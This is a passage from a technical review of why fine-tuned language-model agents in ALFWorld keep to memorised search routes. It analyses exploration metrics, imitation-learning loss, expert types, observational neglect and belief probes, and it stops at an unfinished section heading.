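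Three visited cells lie in a row, with useful destinations beyond both ends. The agent walks left, middle, right, middle, left. The stale score is still zero, because going into a dead end and back once is reasonable. If the agent now returns to the middle, it visits that cell and crosses the left connection, each for the third time. The score rises from 0 to 2, so the step is an error. Going on to the right is another error, because the agent crosses the right connection for the third time and the score rises to 3.

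Park and colleagues tested 13 models and found that those with fewer exploration errors were much more successful. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. The maps themselves produce some of this link, because an agent has to find the parts before it can complete them, and wandering through visited cells uses up its steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task, but in the second half of an episode, Gemini kept visiting new cells while Claude tended to head straight for the goal.

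GPT-4.1 completed 92.6% of the tasks when given a written summary of what it had already seen, such as visited cells and parts that were ready, compared with 63.0% without it. The summary also cut its exploration error rate from 0.297 to 0.053. All of the information in the summary was already in the agent's history, so at least on these maps, much of the agent's difficulty was in using past observations.

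The metric always counts entering a new cell as progress, which is a serious limitation for studying route replay. In a household, the agent that opens cabinets 1 to 15 while the mug is on a shelf would make no errors before running out of steps, because each cabinet is new. The metric can detect pointless returns, but not a bad choice among places the agent has not visited. Park and colleagues also caution that the error rates depend on the path an agent takes, and they recommend using them alongside success rates.

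Grams, Betz and Bartelt (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two kinds of failure through the reward an agent misses. In their test, the agent moves through connected rooms and collects up to three balls of different values per episode. They calculate the best result that anyone could have achieved with what the agent had discovered:

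exploration gap = best possible reward − best reward from what the agent discovered

exploitation gap = best reward from what the agent discovered − reward the agent earned

Suppose the three most valuable balls are worth 10, 9 and 8, a total of 27. The agent has discovered balls worth 9, 7 and 5, a total of 21, but earns 12. Its exploration gap is 27 − 21 = 6, and its exploitation gap is 21 − 12 = 9. Grams and colleagues found that most models explored poorly, that larger models explored better, and that coverage fell when the agents had to plan further ahead.

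The same calculation would be useful in ALFWorld. If an agent never sees the pan it needs, its failure counts toward the exploration gap. If it sees the pan in cabinet 2 and walks on, or finds a potato but fails to heat it, the failure counts toward the exploitation gap. But the exploration gap doesn't show why a search went badly. An agent that misses the pan because it replays a training route gets the same score as one that misses it by searching at random.

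### Current models on ALFWorld

Strong models now complete most ALFWorld tasks. In *MemCompiler* (May 2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues reported that, without added memory, Gemini-3-flash completed 92.5% of the 134 unseen tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 70.9%. With A-Mem, a memory system that supplies records of earlier successes, the two models reached 97.0% and 92.5%. Small models can also do well with suitable training. In *UniOPSD* (September 2026), reinforcement learning brought models with three and seven billion parameters to about 83%. Ye and colleagues reached 98.5%, the highest figure in these studies, with Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding exploration in training and letting the model look around before each task.

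Newer models don't necessarily score higher, because results depend heavily on the setup. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 40 image-based tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and OpenAI's Astra 29, while the open-weight models completed between four and eight. Even a leading model can fail at search. In a different environment in the same study, Gemini 4 looked for a plant for 73 rounds, turning 48 times and moving 24 times, without finding it.

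An agent can search well and still score low. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B completed 20.1% of the ALFWorld tasks with a standard prompt. It completed 95.8% of the Pick & Place tasks but none of the cleaning, heating, cooling or lamp tasks. All of these tasks begin with a search for an object, so the model could probably find most of the objects but failed at the later steps.

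None of these studies compared the agents' routes with training routes, so their scores don't show whether the newest models repeat those routes. Even an agent that completes 130 of 134 tasks could be searching in a familiar order and wasting steps. Outside researchers can't compute trajectory similarity for commercial models because they don't have the training records. But they could move the objects, or change what the agent sees at its first few stops, and check whether its route changes.

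## Why imitating expert searches produces a fixed route

An agent trained by imitation learns from recorded expert searches, so the route it learns depends heavily on the expert that produced them. A scripted expert is a program that checks places in the same order every time. An agent that imitates it learns that order, and training penalises any departure from it. An informed expert is given the object's location at the start and goes straight there, so an agent that imitates it learns to make a good first guess, but not what to do when the guess is wrong. Researchers have used both kinds of expert in ALFWorld, and it's unclear which produced the data that Bae and colleagues trained on.

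### Who made the training records

ALFWorld comes with an expert program that Shridhar and colleagues wrote to supervise their own agents. The program splits each task into subgoals, such as finding the object, picking it up and finding the microwave, and completes them in order. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), it searches receptacles in the order given by a table of where each type of object is usually found. It therefore seems to follow a script and not use the object's real location. It completes 116 of the 140 seen tasks and 122 of the 134 unseen ones.

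The expert trajectories used in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) can contain hardly any searching. The paper uses 21,031 expert actions from ALFWorld and describes the trajectories as optimal. If there is one trajectory for each of the 3,553 training tasks, they average 5.9 actions. A Pick & Place task takes at least four actions: go to the object, take it, go to the destination, and put it down. A lamp task also takes at least four, a washing, heating or cooling task six, and a task with two objects eight. Weighted by the number of training tasks of each type, the shortest solutions average 5.8 actions, even if no door needs opening. An expert that averages 5.9 must have gone almost straight to every object, which it could do only if it had the locations.

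The records of Song and colleagues matter most because Bae and colleagues followed the same procedure. Song and colleagues write that ALFWorld provides "a few human-annotated trajectories", and their repository includes the files without identifying the expert. The phrase may come from ALFRED, where a planning program produced the demonstrations and people described them in words. The trajectories average 10.1 turns, about four more than the shortest solutions. Opening doors explains some of the extra turns but probably not all, so this expert probably did some searching.

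| Training set | Size | Average length | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 3,321 trajectories | 10.1 turns | Unclear, probably did some searching |
| *Agent Learning via Early Experience* | 21,031 actions | 5.9 actions, if there is one trajectory per task | Probably informed |

At least some ALFWorld records show an expert searching. In the trajectory from *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, the expert needs a candle and first goes to a toilet that has only spray bottles on it. An expert that knew where the candle was would have had no reason to stop there. The names that papers use for their experts do little to clarify whether they have such knowledge. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) takes 3,200 "expert" demonstrations from the training tasks and adds 2,000 trajectories from "oracle and random policies". "Oracle" usually means a program with access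 to hidden information, but an "expert" may or may not have that access.

### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning looks at the probability that the model gives to each of the expert's actions. For one trajectory, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log π(a₁ | u) − log π(a₂ | u, a₁, o₁) − … − log π(aₙ | u, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

Here u is the opening text with the task, a₁ is the expert's first action, o₁ is the observation that followed it, and so on. π is the model's probability for an action, given everything to the right of the bar. With natural logarithms, an expert action with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, one with 90% adds 0.11, and one with 100% adds nothing. Song and colleagues compute the loss over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes, and they count GPT-4's line of reasoning as part of each action.

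The loss measures only how well the model predicts the expert's actions, not how good the search was. If the expert opened a cabinet, the loss penalizes the model equally for giving probability to a sensible shelf or to the toilet. The loss also covers only histories that occur in the records. If no expert opened an empty drawer, the training data contains no example of what to do after finding one.

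### Imitating an expert that has the object's location

Suppose the training kitchens all have the same list of receptacles, and the mug is in the cabinet in 60% of them, in the drawer in 25% and on the countertop in 15%. An expert that knows where the mug is goes straight to it. These kitchens all look the same to the learner at the start, so it has to use the same probabilities in each. It gets the lowest loss by matching the expert's average choices, choosing the cabinet with probability 0.60, the drawer with 0.25 and the countertop with 0.15.

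This holds for any set of situations that look alike to the learner. Let w(s) be the share of situation s among them, and e(a | s) the probability that the expert takes action a there. The learner must choose a single probability q(a) for each action. Its average loss is:

−Σₛ w(s) Σₐ e(a | s) log q(a) = −Σₐ m(a) log q(a), where m(a) = Σₛ w(s) e(a | s)

So the loss depends on the expert only through m, the average of its actions over the situations. If the learner uses q instead of m, its loss rises by Σₐ m(a) log(m(a)/q(a)). This increase can't be negative, because its negative, Σₐ m(a) log(q(a)/m(a)), is at most zero. Since log x is never more than x − 1, that sum is at most Σₐ (q(a) − m(a)), and m adds up to 1 while q can't add up to more. The increase is zero only when q and m are the same, so the learner minimizes its loss by reproducing the average.

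In the mug example, copying the average gives a loss of 0.94. Treating the three places as equally likely gives 1.10, and putting 98% on the cabinet and 1% on each of the others gives 1.85.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and call it policy averaging. They call the difference between how the expert and the learner choose actions the "imitation gap", which can lead to poor performance when the expert sees more than the learner. Their example, 1D-Lighthouse, is a line of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it. The learner sees only nearby cells, such as those one step away.

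With N = 4, the expert needs four steps. A sensible learner would walk in one direction until it could see the end of the line, which takes three steps. Half the time the goal is there, one step away, and otherwise it is seven steps back, so this search averages 3 + 4 = 7 steps. In the middle of the line, the expert goes left in half the cases and right in the other half, so the imitator picks a direction at random at every step. It takes nine steps on average to get within sight of either end and four more to reach the goal, 13 in total. With N = 10, the sensible search averages 19 steps and the imitator averages 91. In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues found that learners did better when the expert's view was closer to their own.

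Averaging alone would produce a random walk, so the fixed route also depends on how the agent picks its actions. Song and colleagues ran their fine-tuned agent at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable output. An agent run this way checks the cabinet first in every kitchen, even though the mug was there in only 60% of its training cases. In 1D-Lighthouse, if the goal were on the right in 51% of the training cases, the same setting would make the imitator go right every time, which is the sensible search in that task.

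If the fixed route came only from always picking the most probable action, letting the model choose more randomly should reveal other routes. The evidence is mixed. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentGym, a model trained on ALFWorld and other environments. It completed 61.9% of ALFWorld tasks with a single deterministic try, and 99.3% at least once in ten random tries at temperature 1. Song and colleagues also gave their agent ten tries, but its success rose only from 60.0% to 62.1% on seen tasks and from 67.2% to 69.4% on unseen ones, three more tasks in each set. Song and colleagues' agent may have learned a much narrower range of behavior, or its tries may have been less random.

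#### After the first guess fails

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a more damaging effect of an informed expert, which is that it never shows how to gather information. In the paper's example, one of two doors hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door earns 10 points and opening the tiger door loses 100. Listening loses one point and, in the simplest version, reveals which door has the tiger. The expert already knows this, so it never listens. An imitator therefore picks a door at random and averages −45 points, while an agent that listened first would get 9, ignoring the discount for later rewards.

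Imitating an informed expert does less harm in a household search, because each guess about where to look also gathers information. An agent that picks the wrong drawer loses only two actions and learns that the mug isn't there. But an informed expert never finds an empty drawer where it expected a mug, so its records don't show how to continue from one. The agent's next step depends on what the original model learned before fine-tuning and on how it generalises from other histories. It might try another likely place, open the same drawer again or start on the cabinets. An agent can learn a fixed first stop from such records, but they don't explain why it would follow a long route through one empty place after another.

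They also make it harder to interpret the 84.5% of search sequences that Bae and colleagues counted as repeated routes. If their expert was informed, a Pick & Place search in the training records has only two stops, the object's place and the destination. A new search that matches either stop has a trajectory similarity of 0.5, well above the 0.33 threshold they used to count a route as repeated.

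An informed expert can teach good searching if it also supplies the right action for histories that the agent produces itself. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) uses a related procedure, in which the agent attempts ALFWorld tasks, GPT-4o uses hidden information about the game to correct the failed attempts, and the agent trains on the corrections. Suppose an informed expert always pointed straight to the mug after an empty cabinet. Among the kitchens where the cabinet is empty, the mug is in the drawer in 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% of cases and on the countertop in 37.5%. By the same averaging result, the agent would learn exactly these probabilities for the mug's location, and it would update them correctly after every empty place.

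An agent that picked places at random with these probabilities would need 1.78 looks on average to find the mug, while one that always picked the most probable place would need 1.55.

### Imitating an expert that searches in a set order

A scripted expert explains a long fixed route much better. Suppose its order for mugs is cabinet 1, cabinet 2, drawer 1, countertop 1, shelf 1. Leaving out the commands that open and close doors, one of its records might look like this:

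| Last stop | What the expert finds | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet 1 | Two plates | Go to cabinet 2 |
| Cabinet 2 | Nothing | Go to drawer 1 |
| Drawer 1 | A fork | Go to countertop 1 |
| Countertop 1 | A mug and a loaf of bread | Take the mug |

A single rule produces every action in the last column:

next action = take the mug, if it is there; otherwise, go to the next place on the list

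The task, the last stop and whether the mug is present are enough to predict the expert perfectly. A learner that uses only these three facts can reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible, so it can ignore the plates, the fork and the bread without increasing its loss. In a new home it also has to read the opening list, because some places on its route may not exist there. But it can follow the route from one empty place to the next without using anything it has seen there.

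Training does strongly favor a model that responds to seeing the mug. Suppose the expert looks in five places per search on average. After each look, a model that ignores its observations can do no better than give "go on" a probability of 0.8 and "take the mug" 0.2, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that detects the mug can reduce this loss to zero. Imitating a scripted expert should therefore produce an agent that follows a fixed order but stops when the object appears. The agent that walked past a pan in cabinet 2 made a different error, since the expert would have taken the pan.

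Shridhar and colleagues tested an agent that received only its own past actions and no observations. It completed none of the tasks, and they concluded that "memorizing action sequences is an infeasible strategy for agents". This rules out blind replay but not a fixed search order, because an agent following a fixed order still needs to observe which receptacles are in the room and whether it has found the object. The full agent, which did receive observations, learned habits of this kind. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of searching all the drawers in a kitchen for a knife, and report that such habits carried over to the 3D simulator better than what an identical agent had learned from recorded demonstrations. The full agent still completed only 10% of the unseen tasks there.

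Another test removed the opening list of receptacles from the text that the agent keeps reading. The list helped the agent name receptacles correctly in unseen rooms but may have been unnecessary in seen ones, which suggests that the agent had memorised some of the training rooms' contents. This agent was a small network from 2020, and larger language models may rely on the list more.

### When keeping to the order is a mistake

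A fixed order can be the best way to search. With the training frequencies of 0.60 for the cabinet, 0.25 for the drawer and 0.15 for the countertop, searching in that order takes this many looks on average:

0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55

No other order takes fewer. Finding the cabinet empty doesn't change the order of the remaining places. It rules out the cabinet and divides the other probabilities by the same number, 0.40, so the drawer is still more likely than the countertop. If a perfect searcher learns from an empty place only that the mug isn't there, it follows the same route in every kitchen with these receptacles.

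Now suppose that in the new home the frequencies of the cabinet and the countertop are the other way round. The old order takes much longer:

0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.45

Starting with the countertop would bring the average back to 1.55. The difference is even larger when counted in actions, because checking a cabinet or drawer takes two actions and checking a countertop takes one. The old order now averages 4.3 actions, compared with 2.1 for the best order.

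The agent that keeps to its old order does badly here, but it makes a mistake only if it could have learned of the change. In a single search for one mug, an empty cabinet isn't enough to reveal the change. The agent needs other evidence, such as a note in the task, earlier searches in the same home, or other objects it sees along the way.

For example, suppose that nine in ten kitchens have the training frequencies and one in ten has the swapped ones. Cleaning supplies are in the cabinet in 10% of the ordinary kitchens and 80% of the swapped ones, wherever the mug is. The agent opens the cabinet and finds cleaning supplies but no mug:

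| Type of kitchen | Share of kitchens | No mug in cabinet | Cleaning supplies in cabinet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Swapped | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.068 |

The chance that this is a swapped kitchen has risen from 10% to 0.068/0.104, or 65%. The mug now has a 59% chance of being on the countertop and a 41% chance of being in the drawer, so the agent should go to the countertop. Without the cleaning supplies, the drawer would have been the better choice, by 56% to 44%. An agent that still goes to the drawer is replaying its route despite good reason to change it.

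Training a model to imitate a scripted expert would discourage it from using evidence to make the better choice, even if it could already do so. The expert goes to the drawer whatever else is in the cabinet. If the model takes the cleaning supplies into account and gives the drawer its correct probability of 41%, this step adds 0.89 to the loss. If it ignores them and gives the drawer 100%, the step adds nothing.

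It's unclear how often this matters in ALFWorld, since a good fixed order works well there. The built-in expert searched in an order taken from a table and completed 91% of the unseen tasks, while the fine-tuned agent that Bae and colleagues list completed 71.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the expert never gets a command wrong and may have been allowed more than 30 actions. But it suggests that a fixed order alone needn't cause many failures, as long as the objects are in their usual places. The agent may have learned the order badly, applied it to the wrong objects or made mistakes after the search.

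### Copying past actions

An imitator can also learn to predict the expert's next action from the expert's last one, without using the observation in between. Researchers call this the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanied the right action in training but wasn't the reason for it. For example, a driving model that sees the brake light on its own dashboard could learn to use the light as its cue to brake.

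Training on records from a scripted expert encourages this kind of copying, because "go to cabinet 3" follows "go to cabinet 2" whenever the object isn't in cabinet 2. This pattern may be especially easy for a language model to learn, since the model only has to continue a list of numbers already in the text. A model that relies on the numbers and mostly ignores the cabinets' contents will predict most of the search correctly, going wrong only at the end, when the object appears.

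Past actions can also mislead an imitator when the expert has more information. In recordings of the 1D-Lighthouse expert, every walk that starts with a step to the right continues to the right, because the expert could see the goal and stepped towards it. The imitator's own first step is a guess. If it has learned from the recordings to continue in the same direction, it will follow that guess as if it showed where the goal is. When Weihs and colleagues describe a random walk, they assume that training also covers situations that the expert would never get into on its own.

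An informed expert looking for a mug opens a drawer only if the mug is inside, so in its records "take the mug" always follows "open the drawer". A model trained on these records can predict "take the mug" either from seeing the mug or from having just opened the drawer, and both cues work perfectly in training. An agent that learned to rely on its last action would try to take the mug even when the drawer is empty.

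Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent trained only on recorded expert demonstrations completed fewer tasks than one trained with DAgger, a method in which the expert also gives the correct action for situations the agent has reached itself. During DAgger training, they reduced the expert's share of control from 100% to 1%. Without a separate technique for recovering from failed commands, the agent trained on recordings completed 10% of the seen tasks and 9% of the unseen ones in the text version of ALFWorld, while the DAgger agent completed 19% and 22%. This result fits the copycat explanation, but the DAgger agent would also have learned to recover from its own mistakes, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

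### Memorised wording

Fine-tuned agents also depend on the exact wording of their training environment. Fu and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's actions in five ways without changing their meaning, and tested four models based on Llama-3-8B. Two of them, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, had been trained on ALFWorld trajectories. The third, the researchers' own AgentRefine, had been trained on tasks invented by GPT-4o, in which the player makes mistakes and corrects them after reading the environment's response. The loss excluded the mistaken actions, so the model was trained to produce the corrections but not the mistakes. The fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had none of this agent training.

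| Model | Success with original wording | Average with new wording | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| AgentGym | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 49.3% | 44.8% |

Fu and colleagues report that average success fell by 25.6 points for AgentGym and 30.4 for Agent-FLAN. These averages understate the effect of rewording because they include the run with the original wording. Over the five reworded versions alone, success fell by 30.7 and 36.3 points.

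The AgentRefine paper attributes the model's stable results on reworded actions to its practice in correcting mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that AgentRefine had never trained on ALFWorld and so had no ALFWorld wording to memorise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had no such practice, was also barely affected by the rewording. In a separate test with 8,000 training examples and the original wording, AgentRefine completed 48.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, and a version trained without any mistakes or corrections completed 49.3%. Running that version on the reworded actions would show whether the corrections help keep the results stable.

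The rewording test doesn't show that the agents had memorised routes, because it changed only the text of the actions and kept the rooms and objects the same. An agent that keeps sending a command in its old form may never get to search, so its failure doesn't show the order in which it would have looked. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* found the same dependence on familiar interfaces and has the same limitation.

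One of their transcripts comes closer to the behavior that Bae and colleagues describe. In ScienceWorld, the environment of simulated science experiments, the task text mentions that a fork is in the bedroom, but Agent-FLAN looks for it in the kitchen. It also tries to go to a drawer and a countertop, which are places from ALFWorld that don't exist in ScienceWorld. The agent was reusing familiar places, but a single transcript can't show whether it also visited them in a familiar order.

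## Why new observations fail to change the route

A fine-tuned agent may keep to a bad route because it overlooks the object when it comes into view, or it may correctly register that a place is empty and still continue in the old order. Most of the direct evidence is about agents overlooking the object.

### Overlooking an object in view

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a paper by the same four researchers as *STeCa*, describe what they call observational neglect, in which an agent receives an observation but reasons as if it had not. In their example, the agent has to put a clean knife on the countertop. It goes to a table that has a knife on it, writes "I still need to find a knife", and leaves for a drawer. They report how many ALFWorld episodes contained such neglect:

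| Agent | Successful episodes | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 10% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7% | 77% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

In the trained agents, neglect is ten or eleven times as common in failures as in successes, partly because an agent that walks past the only knife will usually fail. Failed episodes are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to overlook something, but length alone can't explain the gap. The expert trajectories in the training data average about eight turns. If successful episodes are that long, a 7% rate of neglect means a risk of about 0.9% per turn, which would add up to only 36% over a failed episode of 50 turns.

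The rise from 20% to 77% is in the share of failed episodes that involve neglect, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the rate of neglect. Suppose a prompted model fails 80 of 100 tasks and a fine-tuned one fails 21. Each then has about 16 failed episodes with neglect (20% of 80 and 77% of 21). Fine-tuning could have removed other causes of failure, such as badly formed commands. A weak model may also rarely get as far as the object, which gives it few chances to overlook it.

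The overall frequency of neglect also depends on the success rates. The chart doesn't name its models, but the paper lists success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. It succeeded on 50.7% of unseen tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 70.8% after the more successful of two kinds of reinforcement learning. At the rates in the table, neglect would occur in about 42% of episodes after supervised fine-tuning and 25% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would therefore have made neglect much rarer, although neglect's share of the failures hardly changed.

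The prompted model's overall rate must be between 10% and 20%, whatever its success rate. Neglect therefore probably became more common with supervised fine-tuning, if the prompted model was the same small model before training. It may have been a different model, because the paper's other prompting experiments used DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger. The difference could therefore also come from model size.

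### Measuring a belief with yes-or-no questions

To find out what happens when an agent neglects an observation, Wang and colleagues interrupted it with questions. They took the history of the episode, added a question such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. The measurement has three steps:

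answer = score for "yes" − score for "no"

belief = answer with the history − answer without any history

true belief value = belief if the correct answer is "yes", −belief if it is "no"

The second step corrects for the question's wording, since a model may tend to answer "yes" to a certain question whatever has happened. After the third step, a positive value means that the agent favors the true answer.

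Suppose the agent has just seen a knife on the table and is asked whether one is there. It gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 2.5, so its answer is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5. Without the history, the scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the bias is −0.2. The belief is the answer minus the bias, −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3, which means the history shifted the agent toward "no". Because there is a knife, that shift is wrong, and the true belief value is also −0.3. If the table had been empty, the same scores would have given a true belief value of +0.3.

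The second step of the correction subtracts the model's prior knowledge along with the effect of wording. For example, a model may answer "yes" without any history because it has learned that knives are often on tables. If the probability of "yes" is 60% without the history and 55% with it, "yes" is still the more likely answer, but the true belief value is −0.2. The probe therefore measures how far the episode has moved the agent toward or away from the truth, which isn't quite the same as what the agent believes.

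Wang and colleagues compared the probe's answer with the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". The probe is therefore a good predictor of what the agent will write, but the agreement is weaker evidence of a separate inner belief, because the same model produces both the answer and the thought from the same history.

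### The belief at three moments

Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of neglect from agents trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and applied the probe at three moments. In the knife example, these are before the agent decides to go to the table, after it sends the command but before the simulator replies, and after the reply lists the knife.

| Moment | Average true belief value |
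|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to zero |
| After the action, before the observation | Clearly negative |
| After the observation | Slightly higher, but still negative |

The agents started without a strong belief, leaned toward the wrong answer as soon as they acted, and hardly corrected it when the observation arrived. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. They describe the belief after the action as strong, but all the averages lie between about −0.4 and 0.1. If these are ordinary logits, −0.4 means odds of only about three to two against the truth. Some individual beliefs may have been much stronger than these averages.

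The negative value at the end is expected, because Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and the probe nearly always agrees with the next thought. The drop before the observation is more interesting, since just sending the command seems to make the agent expect the wrong thing. Training could be responsible. An expert finds nothing at most of the places it searches, so a model that imitates it may learn to expect nothing at the next one. But Wang and colleagues don't report the same three measurements for cases in which the agent did notice the object. If the belief also drops in those cases, the drop can't explain why an agent overlooks things.

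When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the critical observation, the same failure persisted in 95% of the cases, so long histories are not the main cause. In the grid experiment by Park and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had trouble using earlier observations, whereas the fine-tuned agents ignored the one they had just received.

### Adding the true state to the history

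To test whether the wrong belief causes the failure, Wang and colleagues took the same cases and added a description of the environment's true state to the history. The true belief values became positive for both kinds of agent, and their success rates rose markedly.

The agents could complete many of these tasks once they had the right information, so their planning was not the main obstacle. The result doesn't show how much of the failure came from belief inertia, because a description of the true state can include things the agent has never observed, such as the location of a second object. That information would help even an agent that neglected nothing. A stricter test would repeat only the neglected observation, word for word, which would add no new information. Another would add the true state to failed episodes in which the agent had not neglected any observation. If success rose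 just as much in those episodes, inertia would explain little of the improvement.

The 100 cases may also be unusual, because the agents succeeded in more than 30% of them even without the added description. A fine-tuned agent with the neglect rates in the first table would have to complete over 82% of all its tasks to succeed in 30% of its episodes with neglect. The best ordinary fine-tuned agent in the paper completed 65.7%.

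An experiment outside the household setting separates the effect of a reminder from the effect of the answer. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed a file with the complete solution in the working directory of agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They then gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, different amounts of help:

| Help given | Used the file | Completed the task |
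|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| A reminder to reflect on its observations, when the file first appeared | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| An instruction to find and run the file | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The reminder, which didn't reveal the solution, raised success by 4.1 points, compared with 25.8 for the explicit instruction. If household agents respond similarly, much of the improvement in the true-state test may come from telling them the answer.

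### Clues that the agent is not looking for

The planted solutions also show how agents treat useful information they weren't looking for. In household search, the evidence that should change a route is often incidental, such as cleaning supplies in a cabinet where the agent expected a mug. In 97.5% of its attempts in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw help text offering a command that returns the complete solution. It used the command in 0.5% of attempts. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agent's reasoning in the attempts where it saw the command but didn't use it. That model found no mention of the command in 78.3% of these attempts, and no suspicion of a trap in any of them.

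The evidence that fine-tuning makes agents more likely to ignore what they see is mixed. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the first copy used the solution in 3.7% of its attempts and the second in 6.3%. Over ten attempts, the figures were 26.9% and 41.5%. In the terminal tasks, the AppWorld copy used the solution in 40.8% of attempts and the other copy in 50.3%, mainly because the AppWorld copy came across the solution file less often. Once they had seen it, the two copies used it about equally often (62% and 63%). Two models without this training, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, used the AppWorld solution less than either copy, so narrow fine-tuning can't be the only reason that agents ignore new observations.

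Engländer and colleagues suggest that when the environment never contradicts the expert in the training recordings, agents learn to look for a particular piece of information and act on it, but not to notice anything else. Imitating a scripted expert could have much the same effect, because nothing the expert finds changes the order in which it searches.

Models with no training for the task also show some bias toward old beliefs, though in text it is small. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models explore three connected rooms with twelve objects, then secretly moved or turned four objects and had the models explore again. They measured whether the models' remaining errors were biased toward the old arrangement. For positions, a score of zero means no bias. For orientations, the score is the share of turned objects that the model still reported as facing the old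 way.

| Model | Position, text | Orientation, text | Position, images | Orientation, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5 | 5.5% | 34.7 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.7 | 7.9% | 14.4 | 51.1% |

In text, both models identified about 98% of the changes. The high scores with images may be partly due to poor perception, since both models also struggled to tell which way objects faced before anything changed. ALFWorld agents usually work in text, where these larger models updated fairly well. The small fine-tuned agents that Wang and colleagues studied may therefore neglect observations because of their size, their training, or both.

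### Uncertainty over the course of a search

Bae and colleagues tried to measure whether a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B agent becomes more certain about the object's location as it searches. The agent doesn't state any probabilities for locations, so at each step they took the probabilities of all its possible search actions and added up those that inspect the same type of place:

b(ℓ) = (sum of π(a | h) over all actions a that inspect ℓ) / Z

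Here ℓ is a type of place, such as cabinet, π(a | h) is the model's probability for action a given the history h, and Z is the total probability of all search actions. Dividing by Z makes the b values add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives 30% to cabinet 1, 10% each to cabinet 2, drawer 1 and the countertop, and the remaining 40% to actions that don't search anything. Then Z is 0.6, and the inferred belief is 67% for the cabinets and 17% each for the drawer and the countertop. The entropy of this belief is 0.87, using natural logarithms.

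Bae and colleagues compared the agent with their own method, which uses the same model but keeps explicit probabilities for the locations. They followed both from the start of the search until the object first appeared, in successful episodes only:

| | Fine-tuned agent | Belief-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in entropy per step | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fall over the whole search | 0.39 | 0.87 |
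| Episodes in which the belief became sharper | 59% | 84% |

With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.39 is like narrowing six equally likely types of place to about four, and a fall of 0.87 is like narrowing them to two and a half. The fine-tuned agent seems to have learned less from its search, and in 41% of its successful episodes its belief didn't become any sharper.

But the inferred belief is a forecast of the agent's next action. If an agent always searches the cabinets in order and assigns 100% probability to its next stop, its entropy is always zero, so its belief never sharpens. Another agent might start out unsure but begin to follow the cabinet numbers, so that after cabinet 4 it gives 95% to cabinet 5. Its entropy falls steadily, even though finding each cabinet empty doesn't change its route. Both agents are replaying a route, but the change in entropy suggests that the first learned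 nothing and the second learned a lot.

Entropy can also rise when an agent uses an observation well. If the mug has a 90% chance of being in the cabinet and a 5% chance each of being in the drawer or on the countertop, the entropy is 0.39. When the agent finds the cabinet empty, the chances for the other two places rise to 50% each and the entropy rises to 0.69. The agent is now less certain where the mug is, even though it has ruled out the most likely place.

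The comparison also favors the belief-guided agent because that agent chooses its steps by how much it expects them to reduce the entropy being measured. According to the pseudocode in the supplement, it also raises the probability of a place after seeing the object there. If the final measurement comes after that update, some of the agent's larger fall in entropy comes from finding the object rather than from searching well. The comparison also leaves out failed episodes, so it does not cover the searches in which keeping to the old route would have done the most harm.

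### How much of route replay neglect can explain

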